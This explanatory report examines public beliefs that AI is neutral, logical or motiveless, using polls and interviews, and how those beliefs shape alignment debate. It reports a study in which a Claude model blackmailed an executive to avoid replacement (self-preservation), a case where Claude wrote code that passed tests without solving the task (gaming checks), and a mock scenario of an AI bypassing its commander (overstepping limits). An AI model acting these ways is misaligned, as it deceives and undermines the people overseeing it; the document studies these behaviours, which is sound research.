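# Public Beliefs That AI Is Objective, and Their Effect on Debate About AI Alignment

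## What people mean when they call AI objective

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers broadly to computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as screening job applications, choosing news stories or answering questions in ordinary language. Many people describe these systems as objective. They may mean any of four things: that AI is neutral, favouring no group or viewpoint; that it is logical; that it has no emotions; or that it has no motives of its own. "Belief in AI objectivity" can refer to all four together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

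The belief that AI is objective matters to the public debate about AI alignment. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a conference paper, defines alignment as the attempt to get artificial systems to pursue the objectives people actually have in mind. Alignment researchers warn that AI systems can deceive people and pursue goals nobody wanted. Someone who pictures AI as a large calculator may find this warning confused before hearing any evidence, because they don't think a calculator can deceive anyone or have goals.

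### Four separate beliefs

People who call AI objective may mean that it reasons logically, is neutral, has no emotions or has no motives. None of these four properties follows from the other three, because each can be missing while the others are present. A coin toss between two job applicants is neutral and involves no emotion or motive, but it involves no reasoning either. A tax formula can use correct arithmetic and still favour homeowners over tenants. A bookkeeper can be grieving and still add up a column of figures correctly, with no stake in the total. A chess program calculates, plays every opponent alike and has no emotions as far as anyone knows, but all its moves serve the goal of winning.

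The chess program has a motive if any goal that steers behaviour counts as one, but not if a motive has to be a felt want. By the broader definition, AI agents have motives too, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as systems designed to pursue goals that users often state in plain language. But a goal that a user supplies is hardly the system's own motive. Ordinary users disagree about this too. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, some participants read a flattering reply as the chatbot's attempt to persuade them, while others insisted that the chatbot was merely predicting text.

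Some people distinguish between these beliefs when a questionnaire asks about them separately. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, gave 1,013 German adults a true-or-false test in 2023. About 46% agreed that an AI's answers may be biased because of its training data, and 31% agreed that AI language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can intentionally lie. At least 15% of the sample therefore agreed that AI may be biased but did not agree that it can intentionally lie. About 41% answered "don't know" to each statement.

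It is not settled that AI lacks emotion, at least if "emotion" means something that functions like one. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studies the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models. The researchers had the model write stories about 171 emotion words, recorded the activity pattern for each word, and then strengthened or weakened those patterns. In staged office scenarios where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, an early version did so 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross, recounts that strengthening the "desperate" pattern while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%. Steering the model the opposite way reduced it to zero.

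Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" without claiming that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even that term is too generous. Fear in a person reorganises the whole system, narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, whereas in Claude they see a learned representation of emotion concepts that shifts the output as any other context would. They object to the label, but their objection doesn't cast doubt on the blackmail figures, which a system with no feelings could have produced.

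### Shortcuts, minds and old ideals

A folk theory, or lay belief, is an informal account of how something works and why it acts as it does. The psychologist Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that experts have folk theories too, since "folk" describes the kind of explanation and not the education of the person giving it. People typically take one true feature of a system and treat it as an explanation of the whole system.

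The folk theory closest to objectivity is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut "a machine did it, so it is accurate and unbiased". The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar formulated it in 2008 with news readers in mind. In the wording that Waddell (2025) quotes, the reader assumes that a machine choosing the news "must be objective in its selection" and has no ideological slant. Sundar and Kim (2019) extended the idea to security. Their 160 participants made airline reservations and were more willing to reveal a credit card number to a machine agent than to a human one. Yang and Sundar (2024) later built a seven-item scale for the heuristic from three surveys with a total of 1,129 participants. The descriptions of machines behind the scale include "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous", so the heuristic is not entirely favorable to machines.

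Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle measured belief in AI's objectivity by asking whether an AI performing a task is "unbiased", "error-free", "objective" and "accurate", then averaging the four answers. The answers correlated fairly well, which suggests that people tend to hold these beliefs together. Because the answers were averaged, a high score does not show whether a respondent trusts the AI to be fair or only to calculate correctly.

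Researchers who study mind perception measure how far people credit an entity with the capacity to think and plan, and with the capacity to feel. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues called the first capacity agency and the second experience. Other researchers count one dimension or three (*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, 2025), but the two-part version is the most common. People generally credit AI with more agency than experience, according to the literature reviewed in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, found the same gap in the United States, where participants gave AI in general 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on a seven-point scale. Their sample was only 46 passers-by at places like community fairs and a museum, so the exact figures deserve little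 weight. The distinction matters more, because people connect agency with moral responsibility, and experience with the capacity to suffer harm.

The origins of these beliefs are not well documented. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports experiments from University College Dublin in which people rated AI as far more reason-driven than humans. It points to fiction as a source, since many fictional robots have no emotions or struggle to understand newly acquired ones. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Calculators and computers are another likely source. A calculator gives everyone the same correct answer, and the trust people develop as a result can spread to questions that arithmetic can't settle, such as who deserves a job.

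Objectivity can also mean freedom from human judgment, an older ideal in science and public administration. Nineteenth-century scientists prized photographs and self-recording instruments partly because no observer had shaped the result. By the same reasoning, removing the person from a decision should also remove the bias. This reasoning doesn't hold for a language model, because human judgment still shapes its output.

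### How developers build a language model

A language model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it written by people, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Human choices affect the model through what people wrote and which text the developers collected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most of this text comes from Western sources, and cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

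Political slant can also enter a model through its training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified political texts in the datasets behind open-source models. Every dataset leaned left, and the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances. This correlation does not prove that the data caused the slant. But most of the models showed the slant even before the later stages of training, so those stages cannot be the whole explanation.

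A freshly pretrained model continues text, which may not answer a question helpfully, so developers train it on sample instructions paired with good responses. They then ask people which answers are better and adjust the model's weights to produce more of the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model therefore comes to reflect the raters' tastes and any guidance the company gave them. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training will reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

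Finally, the company builds the model into a product, adding standing instructions, filters and settings that make the output more or less varied. Lin uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to show how rules can be imposed both in training and in the product. Its developers trained it under constraints that the state required, and the official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Because the weights are public, independent groups have retrained or edited the model to answer such questions while keeping most of its abilities.

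Lin argues that there was never a neutral model underneath for those groups to uncover. Before any human ratings, the model already reflected the norms and omissions of the text it was trained on, and training on ratings changes the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. The retrained versions do refuse less, but someone also chose the material used to retrain them.

### A training objective is not objectivity

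Engineers call the quantity that training raises or lowers the "objective", which can be confused with "objective" in the sense of impartial. In pretraining, this quantity is a penalty, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is almost zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

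Suppose a sentence about a nurse continues with "she" nine times in ten in the training text, and with "he" once. If the model gives "she" a probability of $q$, its average penalty is $-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.9$. The model therefore scores best by matching how often each word appears in the text, whatever the true share of women among nurses. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes the learning objective as matching the data rather than finding the truth.

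The word "rational" can mislead in a similar way. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* cites a textbook definition in which an AI agent picks the action it expects to maximise its performance measure. Somebody chose that measure, so a news feed that maximises clicks could be perfectly rational in this sense.

### The career-gap rule

Equal treatment can produce an unequal result, even in software much simpler than a language model. Suppose an employer's software rejects every applicant with a career gap. One hundred men and 100 women apply, and all would do the job equally well. Ten of the men have a gap, as do 40 of the women, many of whom stopped work to look after children. The software passes 90 men and 60 women.

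The rule treats every gap alike, does not use sex as an input, and involves no emotion or hostile motive. But a woman is only two-thirds as likely as a man to pass, so men make up 60% of the shortlist from an evenly split pool. The rule is neutral in procedure but not in effect, and two people who disagree about whether it is "objective" may be judging different things, one the procedure and the other the effect.

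In this example, career gaps don't predict poor work, and the employer loses 50 capable people. If gaps did predict poor work, the rule would have a benefit to weigh against the disparity, and it would be harder to argue against. A system trained on past hiring records could learn a similar rule without anyone writing it down, if earlier managers avoided people with gaps.

### Bias, deception and misalignment

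A system is biased, in the sense that fits the career-gap rule, if its outputs systematically favor or disfavor a group or viewpoint, whether or not anyone intended it. An investigator tests for this bias by comparing outputs, without considering the system's inner life.

Deception sounds as though it needs a liar. Many AI researchers nevertheless use the word behaviourally, for behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others and serves the system's goal, with no claim about feelings. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) takes its version from the study of animal signals. A harmless hoverfly with the stripes of a wasp misleads birds, and a biologist can say so without any theory of what hoverflies intend. On the survey's formal definition, a signal is deceptive when three things hold:

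- The receiver forms a belief out of line with the sender's own.
- The receiver acts reasonably on that belief.
- The action benefits the sender, or could.

This separates deception from hallucination, the fabrication of false content by a model that gains nothing from the reader's mistake.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) identifies "the sender's own belief" without assuming that the sender has a mind. It uses a test from Ward and colleagues, under which a system believes a statement if it acts as though it observes the statement to be true, and would act differently if it observed it to be false. For example, a sales program with 40 units in stock might tell customers that only two remain, and sell more as a result. It keeps accepting orders well past two, but if its stock figure were set to two, it would stop after the second sale. By Ward's test the program believes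 it has 40 units, so by the survey's definition it is deceiving its customers.

The behavioural definition doesn't distinguish between falsehoods produced for different reasons. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) contrasts a model that repeats a popular misconception because its training favours those words with a model that favours a falsehood because the falsehood will mislead. The behavioural definition works well enough for sorting risks, but explaining why a system produced a falsehood requires evidence about its mechanism. The choice of definition also affects how to read the German test, in which the researchers marked "can intentionally lie" as false. Someone who defines lying by behaviour could reasonably have ticked "true".

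Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intended. Anthropic describes a simple case in which Claude had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its correct solution was too slow. All the test lists happened to share a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, so Claude submitted code that passed the tests but did not work for lists in general. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made Claude cheat this way more often, but the code would not have done what the task required regardless of what caused Claude to write it.

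In everyday reasoning about AI, people can combine the four beliefs into a short argument that AI has no feelings, so it has no motives, so it can do no wrong. The first step moves from a claim about experience to a claim about agency, and the chess program casts doubt on it. The career-gap rule casts doubt on the second step, because it excludes capable women even though it has no motive.

The inference from "no feelings" to "no wrong" is partly right, because software is a poor target for blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Lin cites, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The customer had still been misinformed. There is a fair amount of evidence on how many people make this inference about bias and whether it leads them to dismiss warnings, including experiments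 in which people showed less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. There is much less evidence on misalignment.

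## What opinion surveys find

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI, from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The best-known polls cover whether people use AI, trust it or worry about it. Questions close to objectivity are much rarer. In the most useful ones, pollsters ask Americans whether AI is a neutral tool, whether it would treat job applicants alike, and whether a fair judge needs feelings. National polls contain almost nothing on whether AI has motives of its own.

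### Neutrality

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,000 US adults from 25 to 30 June 2025 for *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*. It asked them directly whether they would describe generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, as a "neutral" tool. About 39% said no, 35% said yes and 26% were unsure.

Verasight calls the 39% a plurality. That is true of the 1,000 people who answered, but the sample is too small to show that it is true of Americans. The exact figures are 38.7% and 35.4%, a gap of 3.3 points. Both shares come from the same people, so the 95% margin of error on the gap is

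$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.387+0.354-(0.387-0.354)^2}{1000}}\approx 0.053,$$

or about 5 points either way. This assumes a simple random sample. On that assumption the margin for a single percentage would be at most 3.1 points, but Verasight states 3.8, presumably because it weighted the answers to match the population. Stretching the margin on the gap in the same proportion gives about 6.5 points. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from roughly 10 points in favour of "not neutral" to 3 points in favour of "neutral". Verasight would have needed nearly 4,000 respondents to distinguish a gap of this size from zero. The survey does show that neither view had a majority and that about a quarter of adults had no settled answer.

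The wording is a bigger problem than the sample size. The "yes" option also included the statement "It all depends on how it is used", while the "no" option included the claim that generative AI comes with a set of assumptions however people use it. The question therefore combines whether AI is impartial with whether its effects depend on the user. Someone who thinks ChatGPT leans left, but that a careful user can correct for it, might well choose "yes", while someone who finds it even-handed between the parties but thinks it takes American habits for granted might choose "no". The share of people who believe AI is impartial could therefore be higher or lower than 35%.

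The phrase about use does matter for alignment, though. Taken literally, it rules out misalignment, because if everything depends on how people use the tool, any harm must come from the user. It is unclear how many of the 35% meant it that literally.

### Consistency in hiring

There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether people expect AI to treat job applicants equally. For *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023) surveyed 11,004 US adults for the Pew Research Center from 12 to 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They found that 47% thought AI would do better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, 15% thought it would do worse, 14% expected no difference and 23% were not sure.

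Respondents were much less impressed by AI's judgment. Only 27% thought it would be better than humans at identifying well-qualified applicants, while 23% thought it would be worse. Asked about seeing potential in applicants who don't quite fit the job description, 17% said AI would be better and 44% said it would be worse. So many people seem to have thought of AI as consistent but not especially perceptive.

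Treating applicants the same way can still be unfair, as the career-gap rule shows. A respondent could expect AI to be consistent and also expect lopsided results.

Pew asked separately about bias based on race or ethnicity, and 79% of US adults called it a major or minor problem in hiring generally. Among those people, 53% thought the problem would get better if employers used AI more, 13% thought it would get worse, and 32% thought it would stay about the same. The 53% excludes everyone who saw no problem, so it is easy to misquote. Of all US adults, 42% said both that racial bias in hiring is a problem and that AI would reduce it.

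Black Americans were more sceptical of AI. On equal treatment, 38% of Black adults thought AI would do better than humans, compared with 43% of Hispanic adults, 49% of White adults and 57% of Asian adults (a small group of 371, mostly English speakers). Most of the difference between Black and White adults lay in uncertainty, since 30% of Black adults were not sure, against 23% of White adults, while similar shares (17% and 15%) said AI would do worse. Outright pessimism was more common on the racial-bias question. Among people who saw a problem, 20% of Black adults thought AI would make it worse, against 12% of White adults, though 47% of Black adults in this group expected an improvement.

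The gap between education levels was larger than the gap between Black and White adults. Among college graduates, 56% thought AI would be better at treating people equally, compared with 37% of people with a high school diploma or less. This counts against the view that belief in AI's even-handedness is simple ignorance. Graduates may have heard more about human bias in hiring, but the survey does not test this.

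Even so, 71% of adults in the same survey opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision. Since 47% thought AI would be the more consistent judge, and the two figures add up to 118%, at least 18% must have held both views. Two-thirds would rather not apply to an employer that used AI to help choose whom to hire. About half thought that face recognition at work would probably recognise some skin tones less well than others. Someone who expects AI to reduce racial bias in one setting may well expect it to introduce some in another.

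No later national poll appears to have repeated the question about treating applicants alike, and the answer could easily have changed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in February 2026. Verasight's 35% in 2025 does not show a fall from Pew's 47%, because Pew asked how AI compares with humans on one task. A person can easily believe that AI is biased but less biased than a hiring manager.

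### Feelings and fairness

Most Americans are not happy with an unfeeling AI judge, according to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), though they should be if they think AI is fair because it has no emotions. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults from a nationally representative sample and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain.

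One question listed tasks and asked which of them an AI would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human. For acting as a fair judge, 61% of the public said that subjective experience was necessary and 33% said it was not. The researchers split almost exactly the other way, with 33% saying it was necessary and 61% saying it was not. (The averages in the supplementary tables are easy to read backwards, because 1 stands for "requires" and 2 for "does not require". The public's lower average, 1.35 against 1.65, means that more of them thought experience was needed.)

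Only 20% of respondents thought an AI would need subjective experience to accumulate vast wealth, and 31% to hold a convincing online chat, but 68% thought it would need it to serve as a therapist. Many people seem to see judging, like therapy, as work that requires understanding what a situation is like for the person in it.

Most people also doubted that current AI systems have subjective experience. The median estimate of the probability that one did in 2024 was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. Together, these answers suggest that the public sees AI's lack of feeling as a handicap in judging fairly. They don't prove it, because respondents were comparing AI with a skilled human judge and may have applied a high standard. Subjective experience is also broader than emotion, so someone might think that a judge needs to perceive the courtroom but not to feel anything about it.

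The Pew and subjective-experience results are less contradictory than they look. People want a judge to treat cases equally, but also to notice when two cases that look alike are different. About 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, while 14% disagreed. A person can therefore consider an unfeeling AI less dangerous and still think it unsuitable for the courtroom.

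### Fear of AI without a view about its motives

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll on concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Of the Americans polled, 73% were concerned, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned.

The question did not specify how AI might threaten human survival, so the answers don't show that nearly three-quarters of Americans already accept the case for worrying about misalignment, or that belief in AI objectivity is no obstacle to accepting it. One respondent may have imagined a system pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, while another imagined terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus, or generals giving faulty software control of nuclear weapons. Only the first involves misalignment, and someone who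 sees AI as a perfectly neutral tool could be very concerned about the other two.

Roser goes a little beyond the survey's wording when he writes that 73% "believe there is a risk". People can be somewhat concerned that something could potentially happen while thinking it unlikely. The 38% who were very concerned are a safer guide to how many people take the threat seriously.

In Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle's German test, 31% agreed with the item on intentional lying, which is probably the closest thing to a poll question about machine motives. People who fear extinction may also be more likely to believe that machines have motives, but these two figures can't show whether they are, because they come from different questions asked in different countries and years.

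### Distrust of AI and of the people behind it

The belief that AI is consistent coexists with widespread distrust. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew from 17 to 23 February 2026. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Roughly seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

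Most of these answers concern the people and institutions around AI. Someone can distrust AI companies because they seem greedy and still think their software is impartial. The "it depends how you use it" view makes this combination easy to hold, because it places the danger with whoever controls the tool. High distrust in a poll is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped thinking of AI as objective.

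Questions about AI's own output are more relevant to whether people think AI is objective. In a Quinnipiac poll of nearly 1,400 Americans in March 2026, 76% said they trusted AI rarely or only sometimes, and 21% trusted it most or almost all of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools*. But low trust doesn't necessarily mean people think AI is biased, since they may just expect it to make mistakes.

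The same ambiguity affects the surveys on news. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. Of those who had come across AI-generated answers in search results, 50% said they trusted them. But 12% of all respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by humans. The share who expected AI to make news less trustworthy was 19 percentage points larger than the share who expected it to make news more trustworthy.

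People's discomfort with AI-made news is striking because the machine heuristic began as an idea about news readers. Readers may think a machine has no slant but dislike AI-made news for other reasons, such as invented facts or the loss of reporters. The heuristic also concerned a machine that chooses stories, which is a smaller job than writing them. Still, any credit people give AI for neutrality has not been enough to overcome their discomfort.

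Growing use of generative AI has not obviously made people more comfortable with AI-made news. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% the year before, while the share comfortable with fully AI-made news was again 12%. The comparison is rough because the survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), added Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries.

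### What people want from AI

Another way to approach the subject is to ask which qualities people look for in an AI service. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, did this in March 2024 with 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans from online panels. They used quotas so that the samples resembled each population in characteristics such as age and sex. Respondents rated four features from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important), with these averages:

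| Feature of the AI service | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promotion of positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People in the US and Germany cared more about accuracy than about reducing bias. Women rated bias reduction as more important than men did, and supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens rated it higher than other people in their countries did. The party difference was larger in Germany.

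These ratings measure preferences, and it is hard to infer beliefs from them. A German who gave bias reduction a 3 might think that AI is already neutral, or that it is biased but the company's corrections would be worse, or she might never have considered the matter. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that Germans were less aware of such problems, and Germans who used AI little were noticeably less supportive of correcting its output. This is consistent with some people seeing no bias to correct, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

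Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call all four features kinds of "alignment", meaning how well a system meets people's expectations. None of the four involves a system that deceives its users or pursues a goal of its own. A high rating for safety measures shows that people don't want a chatbot to produce bomb instructions, but it is little evidence of whether they think the chatbot could mislead them for its own ends.

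### How wording changes the result

Roser compared five recent American polls and found more negative than positive views in every one, though the size of the difference depended heavily on the answer options. Pew's June 2026 poll let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% did. Another 52% were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good. The negative shares are close, but the positive share is almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll. That difference is too large to be explained by a change in opinion over three months. Many people have mixed feelings, and a poll without a middle option pushes them to one side.

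Question wording also changes the apparent gap between the parties. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of 7 points. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points. The gap may have partly widened between the surveys, since party differences are fairly new. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and still described AI as an issue without strong polarisation. But the "very serious" answer also identifies the most worried people, and the parties may differ more at that extreme than in the middle.

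These party figures cover concern about AI and its perceived risks, but not whether people think it is neutral. They can't show whether Republicans, for example, are more likely to see AI as slanted and less likely to see it as dangerous. If they are, someone warning about AI would face different objections from different audiences.

Survey results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. All five polls in Roser's comparison used probability samples, in which the pollster chooses people at random. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, and some members click through without reading. Roser's example is an opt-in poll in which one in five young adults in the US, those under 30, called the Holocaust a myth. The figure was only 3% when Pew put the question to its own randomly recruited panel. Careless answers distort results most when a belief is rare, because a few of them can multiply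 its apparent support. The Reuters Institute surveys and the German and US survey used opt-in panels, so their large differences are more trustworthy than their small ones.

### Outside the United States and Europe

People in much of the world feel more positive about AI than Americans do. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". The 2025 Reuters Institute survey found a similar split on a smaller scale. Respondents in Japan and Argentina were more optimistic on most questions than those in Denmark, France, the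 UK and the US.

This optimism is not evidence that people believe AI is objective, because they might welcome it for other reasons, such as economic growth, better medicine or a cheap tutor for their children. An impartial machine could be especially attractive in countries where officials take bribes, but that is speculation until researchers ask people there. Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that the Global South is "starkly underrepresented" in survey research on AI. The direct questions about neutrality and equal treatment come from American samples, so the answers cannot be assumed to represent public opinion elsewhere.

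### What a poll answer leaves open

Even a well-worded question leaves respondents to decide what "AI" means. In February 2026 Pew asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Someone thinking of ChatGPT and someone thinking of the computer in *2001* may give the same answer about whether AI is dangerous, but for very different reasons. They may also disagree about whether AI has motives and both be right about the system they had in mind.

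Many people also seem to have no firm belief. A quarter of Verasight's sample was unsure about neutrality, although the question named three familiar chatbots. In Pew's hiring survey, 61% had heard nothing at all about employers using AI in hiring before they gave an opinion on how well it would work. Some of these answers are probably guesses made on the spot, and a news story or a slightly different question could change them.

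It is harder to find out whether a belief affects anything. Dreksler, Law and colleagues point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Suppose a woman tells Pew that AI would treat applicants more equally than a human manager would, then learns that an employer's software has been rejecting women with career gaps. Her belief might lead her to doubt the story or blame the applicants, or it might make her angrier than other people because she had expected better from a machine. A poll that records only her original answer can't show which reaction she would have.

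## What people say in interviews and open answers

Interviews and open-ended questions can show how someone gets from a belief about AI to a judgment about what it did. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) tested chatbots as interviewers, and the conversations brought out arguments that a comprehensive questionnaire had missed. Studies of this kind usually have small samples, and researchers have to interpret what people say. Still, the studies so far suggest that many people don't have one settled theory of AI.

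### General questions and concrete cases

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts over Zoom, including some who didn't use chatbots. She first asked what language models are, how people use them and what they think of them, and then how these systems can be good and bad. Finally, she showed seven mock ChatGPT conversations in which the AI misbehaved and asked whether its behaviour was good or bad, moral or immoral.

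When Banks asked what language models are and how they work, only six of the 28 people mentioned anything negative. By the time she asked directly how AI can be bad, 21 had complained about something it does, but their complaints were mostly about wrong answers and intrusive software. One educator said Microsoft's Copilot "feels very needy" because it kept popping up uninvited.

When asked directly, all but two people gave an example. Fourteen talked about inaccuracy and other problems with the information AI gives, and six talked about bias. A few mentioned AI getting out of control, for instance by taking over the world or training itself without human direction. Alignment researchers have similar worries, but most people thought of other problems first.

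Banks concludes that bad behaviour comes to mind more readily as the questions become more concrete. Her interviews do show this, but partly because she asked for examples of badness and then showed people an AI behaving badly. The early answers are better evidence of what people think about without prompting. They suggest that someone who never mentions deceptive AI may not have considered it.

### Failure to perform and social discord

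Two complaints recurred in most of the mock conversations. Banks calls the first "non-performance", where the AI answers badly, avoids its job or does something other than what the user asked. She calls the second "discordance", where the AI causes friction by breaking social norms, such as by being rude, pushy or insincere.

In one conversation, a user who has had a rough day asks for a confidence boost, and the AI suggests they may just be a flop. Sixteen of the 28 participants called this bad behaviour. Many objected to the cruelty, but ten complained that the AI hadn't done what the user asked.

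The most widely condemned AI was one that told a user who wanted help structuring a paper to embrace chaos, because "logical consistency is a prison". Of the 28 participants, 25 called this bad, while 21 condemned an AI that locked a worker out of leisure activities for 48 hours. One participant wondered how an AI could reject logic, asking "doesn't it function on logic, though?" Others guessed that the system was broken or hacked, and many said they would just switch to another model.

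Non-performance overlaps with misalignment, because in both cases the system does something its user didn't want. But switching models only helps if the user notices the failure. An AI that successfully deceived its user would seem to perform well, so people who think of bad AI as bad service could easily miss the deception.

### Lying and disobedience

In the dishonesty scenario, a user planning a trip to Hawaii gets increasingly absurd suggestions, including a hotel inside a volcano and a rare species of flying dog. Fifteen participants called this bad, four called it good and nine had mixed feelings, often because they found it funny. Eleven described the suggestions as false without implying any intent. Five of the eleven also used the language of deception, such as "lying" or "misleading", and one of these five explained that AI predicts which text fits best "rather than verifying facts".

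The AI gained nothing from inventing flying dogs, so on the behavioural definition this was a hallucination, not deception. Participants' answers therefore don't show that people are reluctant to believe AI can deceive.

The scenario Banks wrote to test unfairness is a better test of whether people will call an AI deceptive. The AI offers a user a coin toss, with another answer as the prize for winning and a donation to a charity for AI welfare as the price of losing. After three straight wins, the AI denies cheating. Thirteen participants described this as manipulation, trickery, cheating or the like. So people do accuse an AI of deception when it seems to benefit, at least in a story they have agreed to treat as real. Some participants, though, blamed programmers who wanted money.

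In the subversion scenario, an AI analyses the weather for a military operation, bypasses the person who asked and sends its advice to higher-ranking officers, declaring the commander's approval "inconsequential". Twenty participants thought this was bad. Five had mixed feelings, mostly because they thought the AI was putting safety first. Participants described the AI as having intentions and acting independently more than in any other scenario. One called it "pretty much rebellion", and another said "he was trying to do that for the safety of the team members". Some found the scenario unrealistic because they had never seen an AI act on its own and were used to chatbots that agree with everyone.

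Several participants objected that the AI had acted without understanding the consequences or being able to answer for them. They saw its lack of a human mind as a reason it should never have made the decision. This is nearly the reverse of the argument that AI can do no wrong because it has no feelings and therefore no motives.

In every scenario, some participants blamed humans. They faulted users for writing poor prompts or failing to walk away, and programmers for causing whatever the system did. One participant said of a misbehaving AI, "It's looking out for its best interests", and added that this would come from whoever programmed it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* also found that users' theories about a manipulative chatbot affect whether they blame the model, its designers or themselves.

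### "Not human" as a reason for trust and for doubt

Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) found in *Reflection of its Creators* that people's accounts of AI centered on "humanness", the traits that people think distinguish humans from other intelligent actors. The researchers, mostly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts, asking open questions such as "Do you trust AI?" and "What does ethical AI mean to you?" Both groups used humanness to explain what AI is like, and both discussed its ethics in terms of the people who make and use it. The experts used slightly different language but held similar views, so expertise doesn't seem to replace this way of thinking.

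People can draw opposite conclusions from the fact that AI isn't human. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. At least nine described chatbots as unbiased, neutral, logical or objective. One lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area said she would rather ask an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than a person who might be prejudiced. Others thought a chatbot couldn't give good personal advice because it has no body, gender or experience of life. Only two gave the model's own social bias as a reason to avoid it.

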